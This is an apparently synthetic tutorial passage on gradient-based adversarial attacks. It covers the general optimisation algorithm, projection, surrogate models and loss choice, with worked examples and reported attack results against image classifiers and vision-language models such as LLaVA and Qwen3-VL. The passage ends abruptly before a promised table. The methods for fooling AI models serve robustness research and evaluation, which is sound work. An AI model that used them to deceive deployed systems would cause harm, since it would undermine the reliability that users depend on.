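# Gradient-based attacks with projection and surrogate models: the general algorithm for optimising adversarial examples

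## What an adversarial example is and what the attacker optimises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint, calculated pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda, which an image classifier had recognised with 57.7% confidence. The picture looked the same to a human, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) reproduce the picture and credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration of the effect, in 2014.

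Researchers have since published many methods for finding such inputs, but most are versions of one algorithm. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes it in general form. The attacker tries to solve a single optimisation problem by picking a starting point, following the gradient of a loss, returning to the allowed inputs after each step, and keeping the best point found.

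### The classifier and its two gradients

A classifier takes an input x and returns one of c classes. For an image, x is a list of d numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that x belongs to the set [0,1]^d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel and therefore d = 150,528. From x the network computes one raw score per class, the logit fₖ(x) for class k, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

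pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability.

The same scheme covers models that don't look like classifiers at first. CLIP measures how well an image and a caption match. To use it as a classifier, each class is written as a caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and the class's logit is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption, multiplied by a constant (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes VLMs Robust?*). Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, use logits and softmax to choose each next token (a word or a piece of one) from a fixed vocabulary, so the tokens are the classes.

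Training and attack both use the gradient of a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from some desired output. Training adjusts the network's weights θ using the gradient with respect to the weights, ∇θL, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image using the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This input gradient has d entries, one for each colour value in the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. Backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that computes ∇θL during training, can also compute ∇ₓL with about the same amount of computation. Some defences alternate between the two gradients. For example, the adversarial fine-tuning that Nie and colleagues analyse first looks for the change to each image that most raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

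### Measuring the size of a change

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number, which the attacker must keep within a budget ε. The choice of norm strongly affects which perturbations the budget permits.

| Norm | Definition | What a budget permits on an image |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ | the number of non-zero entries of δ | a limited number of values change, each by any amount: specks, or a small patch |
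| ℓ₁ | the sum of the absolute values of the entries | a fixed total of change, which the attacker may concentrate or spread thinly |
| ℓ₂ | the square root of the sum of the squared entries | also a shared total, but one large change uses up more of it than many small ones with the same sum |
| ℓ∞ | the largest absolute value among the entries | every value may change, none by more than ε |

(Strictly speaking ℓ₀ is a count and lacks one of the defining properties of a norm, but the name has stuck.)

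Recent work on vision-language models mostly uses ℓ∞ and states the budget in 255ths, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) points out that at ε = 4/255 no value moves by more than 1.6% of its range. At ε = 1/255, each value can change by at most one level.

Budgets in different norms are not comparable. If an attacker shifts all 150,528 values of the image above by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03, an ℓ₂ norm of about 12.2 and an ℓ₁ norm of about 4,722. But an ℓ₂ budget of 12.2 would also allow the attacker to leave the rest of the image unchanged and switch 148 values from 0 to 1, which anyone would notice on a dark background. All four norms only roughly approximate what people see.

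### The attacker's problem

In words, the problem is this: among all valid images within the budget, find the one with the lowest attack loss, where the attack loss is a function that falls as the model comes closer to the error the attacker wants. Pintor and colleagues write it as a constrained minimisation:

minimise over δ: L(x + δ, yₜ; θ)

subject to: ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

Here yₜ is the target class, the wrong class that the attacker wants the model to output. If any wrong class will do, the attacker replaces yₜ with the true class and reverses the sign of the loss. The first constraint is the budget, measured in the attacker's chosen norm p. The second, the box constraint, keeps colour values between black and white. The inputs that satisfy both constraints form the feasible set. Some attacks instead look for the smallest δ that causes an error.

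The attacker optimises a loss as a proxy for the predicted class, because the class itself is a poor guide for a search. It stays constant over whole regions of input space and changes abruptly at their boundaries. A loss built from logits or probabilities usually has a slope within those regions.

Nobody solves this problem exactly for a deep network of practical size. Going downhill would lead to the lowest point if the loss were convex in δ, shaped like a single bowl, but a deep network's many non-linear layers give the loss dips, ridges and flat stretches. A point lower than all its neighbours may therefore still lie well above the true minimum. Trying every possibility is also impractical. Even at a budget of 1/255, with three options per value, the 224 by 224 image can have 3 to the power of 150,528 permitted versions, a number with more than 71,000 digits.

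The attacker rarely needs the exact minimum. Any feasible point where a suitable wrong class has the largest logit is enough, and in an undefended network such points tend to lie close to the original input. Goodfellow's explanation, as Fox and colleagues summarise it, is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances and that small changes across many dimensions add up. If g is the input gradient ∇ₓL, a small perturbation δ changes the loss by roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ. An attacker who may move every value by ε can choose each sign so that all d terms lower the loss, for a total reduction of ε Σ|gᵢ|. In random noise of the same size, most of the terms cancel. If all entries of g were equally large, the attacker's total would exceed the typical random one by a factor of √d, about 388 for the image above. Real gradients are less even and real networks only roughly linear, but the calculation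 shows why a change too faint to see can have a large effect when its direction is chosen deliberately.

Local search works in practice, at least against models without defences. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that are mostly local searches, on ordinary CLIP with Caltech256 images, and the model's accuracy was 0% at ε = 4/255. But local search can get stuck. Pintor and colleagues describe runs that end in a flat region without an adversarial example. These runs would fail even with an unlimited perturbation budget, although an adversarial example would then certainly exist, because the feasible set would include images of every class.

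### What the attacker knows and what the attacker wants

What an attacker can do depends first on their access to the attacked model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute ∇ₓL directly, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. An attacker with access only to scores can submit inputs, read the logits or probabilities, and estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different inputs. An attacker with access only to labels sees the predicted class, which gives no sign of progress until it changes. An attacker who knows nothing about the model and cannot query it has to optimise on a surrogate model and hope that the result transfers. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach against commercial vision-language models.

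Some attackers have access to only part of the model. In *PA-Attack* (2026), the attacker has the vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors, but not the language model behind it. The attack lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on RealWorldQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 73.3% to 57.0% at ε = 8/255.

The term "black-box" covers attackers with different levels of access. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an attacker who can query the model but not look inside. In one experiment, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses it for an attacker who has the weights and gradients and lacks only the details of a random transformation that the user applies to each image. A claim of black-box robustness therefore means little unless the reader knows which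 kind of attacker it refers to.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, a targeted attack only if it causes the chosen one. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so with a perfect search the untargeted problem is never the harder of the two. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested both kinds on four open models, attacking through the vision encoder at ε = 0.05, or about 13/255. A separate language model judged the resulting image descriptions. Untargeted attacks succeeded in 93% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Targeted attacks, which had to make the model describe a particular other image, succeeded in 2% of cases for Phi-3.5-Vision and up to 41% for Granite-Vision. The images were paired at random, so the original could be a dog in a meadow and the target a bedside lamp. The paper calls Phi-3.5-Vision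 highly robust because of the 2% result, although untargeted attacks on the same model succeeded in 93% of cases.

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

The standard summary of such experiments is robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, at a given budget. The quantity that a defender would like to know is stricter, namely the share of test inputs on which the model is right for every δ in the feasible set. Call it worst-case accuracy. If the model is right for every feasible δ, it is also right for the particular δ that the attack returned, so every input that counts towards worst-case accuracy counts towards robust accuracy as well. The reverse fails whenever an adversarial example exists and the attack misses it. Hence

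worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy,

and the gap depends on the quality of the attack.

A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model built on CLIP, on 500 images from the question-answering benchmark VQAv2. The model scored 75.46% on unaltered images. A 100-step attack at ε = 8/255, using one reference answer per question, reduced the score to 26.34%. A stronger procedure at the same ε used several reference answers and attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision, which reduced the score to 0%.

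The results of Fox and colleagues need the same caution. Their white-box attack lowered the accuracy of the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B only from 87.4% to 79.0% at ε = 8/255. Even at ε = 255/255, which lets the attacker submit any image, the model still scored 51.4%. An attacker who can replace a red bus with a blue one should lower accuracy much further. The attack took between 5 and 30 steps, depending on the budget, and was probably too weak to reveal much about the model. Their finding that Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA at the larger budgets is therefore only weak evidence that it is more robust.

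Targeted attacks have also made models look misleadingly robust. Attacks meant to make a vision-language model perceive a chosen image had little success at 4/255 and below. Zhang and colleagues changed the loss to match the image to the chosen one region by region. Their attack succeeded on Qwen3-VL in 38.2% of cases at 4/255, counting a success only if the model named the chosen object, confirmed its presence and denied that the original object was there. An attack that pushed the model towards a fixed answer text succeeded in around 24% of cases, even with four times the budget.

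A low robust accuracy, by contrast, is conclusive for the inputs tested, because worst-case accuracy cannot be higher. In a recent example, Chen and colleagues used random perturbations as a control. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72.67% of questions correctly on MMVP, a benchmark that probes the visual shortcomings of such models. They then applied 50 random perturbations to each image and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly all 50 times, which lowered accuracy to 54.00%. A white-box attack at ε = 4/255, which raised the probability of a chosen wrong answer step by step until the model made an error, lowered accuracy to 10.89%, averaged over three runs. On two other benchmarks, the same attack lowered accuracy from 42% to 8.67% and from 56% to 18.33%. Each benchmark sample had only 100 to 150 questions, but the fall of about 60 points on MMVP is far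 too large for sampling error to explain.

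## The general algorithm, line by line

The algorithm of Pintor and colleagues takes up only a few lines of pseudocode. Written in terms of the points that the attack visits, it looks like this:

1. Start: x₀ ← initialise(x)
2. Model: θ̂ ← θ, or a surrogate for θ
3. Loop: for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1, carry out the next two lines
4. Step: x′ ← xᵢ − α · (a direction computed from ∇ₓL(xᵢ, yₜ; θ̂))
5. Projection: xᵢ₊₁ ← Π(x′)
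6. Selection: return the best of x₀, …, xₙ

The attacker supplies the original input x, the target class yₜ, the number of steps n, the step size α, the attacked model with weights θ, the loss L and the projection Π. The algorithm returns a single point x*, and the perturbation is x* − x.

The start line takes the original input x and returns the first point of the attack path. This can be x itself, x with random noise added, or an input from another class. Always starting at x would be simpler, but the loss is sometimes flat there, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. In his lecture slides *Evasion Attacks*, Biggio (2022) recommends starting from a point in the target class. This is a simpler replacement for an extra loss term that he and his colleagues once used to get around bad regions of the loss.

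The model line takes the attacked model and returns the model that will supply the gradients. Usually the two are the same. The line returns a different model, called a surrogate, when the attacker can't get useful gradients from the attacked model, either because they can't see inside it or because it contains an operation without a useful derivative. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a tiny change in the input usually leaves a rounded number the same.

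The loop repeats the step n times. A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it, so it may be inaccurate over a single large step. With many small steps, the attacker can recompute the gradient after each one.

The step line takes the current point and returns a new one, x′, which may violate the constraints. Without this line, the attacker could only make random changes to the image, and the effects of those mostly cancel out.

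Projection takes x′ and returns the nearest point in the feasible set, or an approximation of that point. Without projection, the attack could fool the model with an image that no file can store, or with one so altered that a human would also classify it differently. The attacker projects after every step, not just at the end, so that each new gradient comes from a point they could submit.

The selection line returns the point on the path with the lowest loss among those that fool the attacked model. The last point may be worse than an earlier one because the loss can rise between steps, for instance when a step overshoots a minimum. An attacker who used a surrogate must also check the result on the attacked model, because a point that fools θ̂ may not fool θ. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks and found that existing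 implementations typically skip this selection and return the last point, so the benchmark tracks the best point itself.

### A worked example

A model with two input values and three classes is small enough to attack by hand. Let the logits be

f_A = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1

f_B = 0.3

f_C = 2x₂ − 1.75

and let the original input be x = (0.50, 0.95), with true class A. The logits there are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15, so the model is right. The attack is untargeted and has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10. It uses sign steps of 0.04, meaning that each input value moves by 0.04 in whichever direction lowers the loss. The loss is f_A minus the larger of the other two logits, which is positive as long as the model outputs A and negative once another class has overtaken it.

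The budget allows x₁ to range from 0.40 to 0.60 and x₂ from 0.85 to 1.05. But no valid input value exceeds 1, so the feasible set stops at x₂ = 1.00.

At the start, B is the higher-scoring rival class, so the loss is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.7. Its gradient is (3, −2), so the attacker should lower x₁ and raise x₂ to reduce the loss.

| Step | Tentative point | After projection | f_A | f_B | f_C | Loss | Output |
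|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | (0.50, 0.95) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | A |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.99) | (0.46, 0.99) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | (0.42, 1.03) | (0.42, 1.00) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.04 | B |
| 3 | (0.38, 1.04) | (0.40, 1.00) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.10 | B |

The first step stays inside the feasible set, so the projection changes nothing. In the second step, x₂ = 1.03 is within the budget but outside the box, so the projection moves it back to 1.00. The model now outputs B, so the attack has succeeded. In the third step, the projection moves x₂ back to the edge of the box again and also moves x₁ from 0.38 to 0.40 to stay within the budget. A fourth step would end in the same corner. The selection line compares the four losses and returns (0.40, 1.00), which in this run is also the last point.

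If the attacker had left out the box constraint, the second step would have ended at (0.42, 1.03), where the logits are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.31 and the model outputs C. For any valid input, f_C is at most 0.25 and always below f_B, so the attacker would have reported an error that cannot happen in use.

A single step of 0.10, followed by projection, would have reached (0.40, 1.00). This works because B remains the stronger rival throughout the feasible set, so the loss is linear there and its gradient is constant. In a deep network the gradient does change, and one question for the early papers on these attacks was how much this matters.

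### From 2013 to projected gradient descent

Most of the algorithm already existed in 2013, when Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They attacked software that detects malicious PDFs from how often certain keywords occur in them. The basic idea of following a classifier's gradient came from earlier work by Golland. Each iteration of their algorithm takes a step of fixed length against the gradient of the detector's score, then projects the new point onto the boundary of the feasible set if it lies too far from the original. Unusually, the feasible set only allowed keyword counts to increase, because removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, whereas adding one is easy.

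In one scenario, the attacker cannot see the detector, so they train a surrogate on 100 files labelled with the detector's answers and run the descent on that. This worked almost as well as attacking with full knowledge of the detector. With full knowledge, adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector.

Unlike the general algorithm, the 2013 version has no choice of starting point and no selection line. It starts at the original file and returns the point where it stops. Biggio co-wrote both papers, so the similarity between the algorithms is not a coincidence.

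Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, put the problem differently. They fixed no budget and asked for the smallest change r that makes a network output a chosen class l. Since they couldn't solve that directly, they minimised a weighted sum,

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0,1]^d

The weight c sets how strongly distance from the original image is penalised. If c is too high, the image hardly changes and keeps its class, and if it is too low, the image changes class but moves further than necessary, so they searched for a value in between. For each c they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients. This way they got AlexNet, an image classifier, to label a series of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches.

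Running L-BFGS for every image was too slow for training on a steady supply of new adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the search down to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

J is the ordinary training loss for the true class y. The attacker wants to increase it, so the step has a plus sign where the general algorithm has a minus. Every input value changes by exactly ε, so the result is on the edge of the budget and needs no projection. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network without defences misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, though with a large ε of 0.25. For logistic regression, which has a linear score, no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more, as in the example above.

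Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) restored the loop in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Their basic iterative method repeats the sign step at a size of 1/255 and, after each step, clips the image to the budget and the range of valid colours. Their rule for choosing the number of steps gives ten at ε = 8/255. They compared the method with the single step on Inception v3, another image classifier, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The iterative method produced better adversarial images at budgets below 48/255 but stopped improving beyond that, while the single step kept lowering accuracy, to nearly zero at 128/255. This is a weak advantage, because shifting every value by the full ε eventually makes the picture unrecognisable to people as well.

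Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the multi-step attack as projected gradient descent (PGD), after the standard method for constrained optimisation:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y)))

As an algorithm, PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in the start line. It begins at a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat the run from many such points.

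The paper's larger contribution was an argument for trusting PGD's results. For each of five images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack that uses only gradients of the loss will not find much better points than PGD. The similar losses are good evidence that, on their small-image datasets, an unlucky starting point was not the main worry, though they concede that the experiment does not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss. It also used only cross-entropy loss, so it provides little evidence about whether cross-entropy is the right loss for an attacker to maximise. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites several studies in which PGD with this loss made models look more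 robust than they were.

### The attacks side by side

Three more attacks belong in the same comparison. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced Carlini and Wagner's attack, which weighs the size of the change against the loss, as Szegedy and colleagues' attack does. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, which also looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Auto-PGD, part of AutoAttack, is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. A dash means the choice is left open.

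| Attack | Start | Model | Step | Projection | Point returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | x | attacked model or surrogate | fixed length, against the gradient | onto the edge of the feasible set | last |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | – | attacked model | L-BFGS on loss plus weighted distance | box only, inside the optimiser | smallest successful change found |
| Fast gradient sign method, 2014 | x | attacked model | one sign step of size ε | none needed for the budget | the only one |
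| Basic iterative method, 2016 | x | attacked model | small sign steps | clipping to budget and box | last |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | x | attacked model | Adam (an optimiser) on distance plus weighted logit loss | none; a change of variables keeps to the box | smallest successful change found |
| PGD, 2017 | random point within the budget | attacked model; surrogate in transfer tests | small sign steps | onto the budget | last of each run |
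| FAB, 2019 | x, or a random point near it | attacked model | towards the estimated class boundary, with a pull back towards x | built into the step | smallest successful change found |
| Auto-PGD, 2020 | random point within the budget | attacked model | sign steps with momentum and self-adjusting size | as in PGD | in AutoAttack, a successful point or else x |

The step column varies the most and the model column hardly varies at all, which reflects what researchers have worked on. Most of these papers assume full access to the model.

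*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks differently, into six components: four losses, three ways of weighting the input values, three norms, a random start or none, a change of variables or none, and four optimisers. These combine into 576 attacks, of which eight were already known. The scheme is better suited to finding new combinations than to debugging. It has no place for a surrogate or for selection, so it would be of little help in finding a bug in the last line of a program. In tests on seven datasets, how well each attack did depended heavily on the dataset, the norm and whether the model had been through adversarial training, which counts against treating any single row of the table as the standard attack.

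### Attacks that fit badly or not at all

The attacks of Szegedy and colleagues and of Carlini and Wagner are penalty methods, which penalise the size of the perturbation instead of capping it. They fit the general algorithm with three changes. The loss includes the distance, the projection enforces only the box, and an outer loop reruns the whole algorithm with different weights. Carlini and Wagner's attack needs no projection, because it computes each colour value from an auxiliary variable that can take any value, using a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. With penalty methods, the attacker can't set the size of the perturbation in advance, and "best" in the selection line means the smallest successful change, not the lowest loss.

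Only mild bending is needed because both kinds of attack have the same two aims. Cinà and colleagues write the underlying problem as minimising two quantities, the loss and the size of δ. Attacks with a budget constrain the size, while attacks with a penalty add it to the loss. Lin, Lucas and colleagues combine the approaches in Constrained Gradient Descent, which keeps ε fixed but includes it in the loss. They consider projection and clipping ad hoc fixes and want the optimiser itself to handle the norm bound.

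Two older attacks, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) and DeepFool, have no loss. They use the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input value. JSMA uses it to choose the single most promising value to change next, and DeepFool uses it to move towards the nearest class boundary. Sheatsley and colleagues show that each of these rules condenses the Jacobian into one direction, so the attacks fit as unusual versions of the step line. They need much more computation, though, because for a 224 by 224 colour image and 1,000 classes the Jacobian has about 150 million entries, a thousand times as many as the gradient of a loss.

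A trained generator is harder to fit into the general algorithm. The attacker trains a second network, G, that takes an image and outputs a perturbation, so that x + G(x) fools the attacked model for as many training images as possible. Training uses gradient descent through the attacked model, but it updates G's weights rather than an image. The general algorithm can describe this training if G's weights take the place of δ and the loss is averaged over many images. After training, the attacker gets a perturbation for a new image from one pass through G, without a loop or gradients, so the algorithm doesn't describe that step.

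Random search doesn't fit. The Square attack, the fourth member of AutoAttack, changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if the loss falls. It has a start, a loop, a way of staying within the budget and a rule for keeping the best point, but no gradient. (An attacker who estimates the gradient by comparing scores is still within the template, because the step line needs only a direction and doesn't care where it came from.)

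Random search is a useful independent check because a model can't stop it merely by having useless gradients. RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended models, flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if robust accuracy is lower under the Square attack than under the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues warn that the flag won't catch every flawed evaluation, since finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

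### Changes that are not additive

All of the perturbations above are something that the attacker adds to x. Other changes are possible. Goodfellow and colleagues also produced adversarial examples by rotating the vector x slightly in the direction of the gradient (a rotation in the space of inputs, which does not turn the picture). To cover such cases, Pintor and colleagues replace x + δ by

x′ = h(x, δ)

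where h is a manipulation function and δ a list of its parameters. These could be an angle, a brightness setting or the amount of padding in a file. The attacker now needs the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which follows from the chain rule:

∇_δ L = (∂h/∂δ)ᵀ ∇ₓ′L

For each parameter, this multiplies how strongly each input value responds to the parameter by how strongly the loss responds to that value, then sums the products. If h(x, δ) = x + δ, the first factor is the identity matrix and we get the original algorithm. The loop and the selection do not change, but the constraints must now define which parameters are allowed.

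The choice of h can determine whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the attacker of the earlier three-class model can change only the brightness, so that h(x, δ) = (1 + δ)x, where δ is a single number. At x = (0.50, 0.95), the derivative of the loss with respect to δ is 3 × 0.50 − 2 × 0.95 = −0.4, so brightening lowers the loss, which is 0.3 − 0.4δ. The class changes only if δ exceeds 0.75, but x₂ reaches its maximum of 1 at δ ≈ 0.053, when the loss is still about 0.28. No valid change of brightness therefore changes the class, although the additive attack succeeded in two steps.

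The general form is most useful for inputs that aren't images. In the PDF attack of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker can change keyword counts only by inserting objects into the file, and h describes how each insertion changes the counts. Counts are whole numbers, so an ordinary gradient step would end up between two permitted values. For such discrete inputs, Biggio and colleagues propose choosing a neighbouring permitted point that lowers the loss and whose change lines up best with the gradient.

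Pintor and colleagues could easily translate the optimised counts back into a working file, but not every representation allows this. If a detector uses n-grams, short sequences of consecutive symbols, many combinations of feature values may correspond to no file. As one remedy, they suggest modifying the real file at every step and choosing the version whose features are closest to where the gradient step would have led. They extended their experiments to two malware detectors, one for Windows and one for Android, and to a model that recognises spoken keywords. They hold that their approach works for any manipulation that the attacker optimises by gradient descent.

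## The loss: targeted and untargeted attacks in one form

The attacker's aim changes only the loss and the test for success in the general algorithm. A targeted attack minimises L(x, yₜ) to move x as close as possible to a chosen class yₜ, while an untargeted attack minimises −L(x, y) to move x as far as possible from the true class y. The starting point, step rule and projection stay the same. Pintor and colleagues cover untargeted attacks in a footnote.

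The two forms look like mirror images, but they behave differently during the search. How differently depends on the loss.

### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the standard training loss for classifiers. For class k it is

CE(x, k) = −log pₖ(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)) − fₖ(x)

A targeted attack minimises −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability of the target class. This loss grows without limit as pₜ approaches 0 and reaches its minimum of 0 when the model is certain of the target class. An untargeted attack minimises log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. This loss has a maximum of 0, when the model is certain of the true class, and falls without limit as p_y approaches 0.

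Both losses flatten out near 0, as the gradient shows:

∇ₓCE(x, k) = −(1 − pₖ)∇fₖ + Σ_{j≠k} pⱼ∇fⱼ

Suppose the model is almost certain of the right answer. In an untargeted attack (k = y), every term has a factor close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes at the start. In a targeted attack (k = yₜ), the factors in front of ∇fₜ and ∇f_y are close to −1 and 1, so the gradient starts at roughly ∇f_y − ∇fₜ and nearly vanishes only after the attack has succeeded.

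A sign step ignores the length of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm as long as the computer can represent it. In a two-class model where the correct class leads by 10, the untargeted gradient is about 22,000 times smaller than the targeted one, but both give the same sign step. If the correct class leads by 20, 32-bit arithmetic stores p_y as exactly 1, and the ∇f_y term of the untargeted gradient disappears. At a lead of a little over 100, the other class's probability also rounds to 0, and the whole gradient is zero.

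The untargeted loss has no lower bound, which matters when the attacker averages it over many images, for example to train a generator of perturbations. Lowering p_y from 0.01 to 0.0001 on an image that already fools the model reduces the loss by 4.6. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 on another image, which may be enough to change the predicted class, reduces the loss by only 0.4. The optimiser can therefore reduce the average loss more on images where the attack has already succeeded.

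### The logit margin

The logit margin avoids probabilities altogether. In its targeted form, it is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class:

L(x, yₜ) = max_{k≠t} fₖ(x) − fₜ(x)

Putting in the true class and reversing the sign gives

−L(x, y) = f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} fₖ(x)

This is the loss from the three-class example. Both forms are negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, which is not true of cross-entropy. The gradient is the difference between two logit gradients and doesn't shrink when the model is confident.

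In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for targeted attacks, using 1,000 MNIST images. With randomly chosen target classes, the margin loss and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but cross-entropy needed ℓ₂ perturbations 20% to 27% larger, depending on how the attack enforced the box constraint. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which seems harsh because three losses built directly on probabilities failed in 26% to 56% of cases. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks with a fixed budget.

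The sign flip also changes the shape of the loss, which is easiest to see when the logits are linear functions of the input. Each difference fₖ − fₜ is then a plane. The targeted margin is the highest of these planes at every point, which gives a convex surface, so descent within a convex feasible set reaches the lowest point from any start if the steps are small enough. The untargeted margin is the lowest of the planes f_y − fₖ, which gives a concave surface, like a roof, so descent ends on whichever side it started. Cross-entropy behaves the same way, because log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) is a smooth version of the maximum.

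For a linear model, a targeted search can't get stuck in a false minimum, but the target class may be out of reach. An untargeted search has more ways to succeed but can still miss all of them. Deep networks aren't linear, so the claim about false minima holds only approximately for them.

### The three-class example with a target

In the earlier example, with logits f_A = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, f_B = 0.3 and f_C = 2x₂ − 1.75, the untargeted attack reached class B in its second step. Suppose the attacker instead targets class C, with the same start, budget and step size. The loss is the larger of f_A and f_B, minus f_C.

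| Step | Tentative point | After projection | f_A | f_B | f_C | Loss for target C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | (0.50, 0.95) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | A |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.99) | (0.46, 0.99) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.17 | A |
| 2 | (0.42, 1.03) | (0.42, 1.00) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | B |
| 3 | (0.42, 1.04) | (0.42, 1.00) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | B |

The first two steps are the same as in the untargeted run. After the second, B has the highest score among the classes other than C, and the loss is 2.05 − 2x₂. Its gradient is (0, −2), so x₁ no longer moves and the projection keeps returning x₂ to 1, where the loss stays at 0.05. C scores higher than B only when x₂ exceeds 1.025, which is outside the valid range, so no valid input is classified as C.

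This would take a little longer to notice with cross-entropy. With −log p_C as the loss, the third step still lowers x₁ because that reduces the probability of A, although A no longer prevents C from being the predicted class. The attack ends at (0.40, 1.00) and the loss falls from 1.119 to 1.099, but B is still more likely than C, at 35.0% against 33.3%.

The failed targeted run also produced an untargeted success, since the model outputs B from the second step on. An attacker who would accept any error should check whether the model misclassifies each point, regardless of the target class.

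### One run per wrong class

The roof-shaped loss suggests a remedy for untargeted attacks: make a separate run for each wrong class and keep the best result. Carlini and Wagner already described an untargeted attack as a cheaper and often less accurate substitute for this procedure. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, turned it into an attack called MultiTargeted. Each run minimises

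f_y(x) − fₜ(x)

for one wrong class t. Unlike the targeted margin, this loss only compares the chosen class with the correct one. If some third class wins, that counts as a success too. In the three-class example, a run for C would end at (0.40, 1.00), where C has overtaken A and the model outputs B.

Their simplest illustration has one input value and three classes. Raising the value brings one wrong class's score closer to the correct class's score, but can't push it higher within the budget. Lowering the value lets the other wrong class overtake the correct one. An attack on the ordinary margin from a random start goes the wrong way half the time, so two starts succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Two runs that each target a different wrong class always succeed. In a more lopsided version, two random starts succeed only 25% of the time.

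The advantage holds for every linear model with a convex feasible set. Each difference f_y − fₜ is linear in the input, so a run can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, and the lowest result over all wrong classes is the minimum of the untargeted margin. Gowal and colleagues also attacked a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an adversarial example existed, but this fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. A good classifier has few wrong classes within reach, so this weakness of ordinary PGD is greatest on the models that are hardest to attack.

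The proof does not apply to a deep network unless the network is linear throughout the feasible set. Gowal and colleagues therefore compared the attacks using the same number of gradient computations for each. The table gives the robust accuracy of three adversarially trained models, with 1,000 steps per run.

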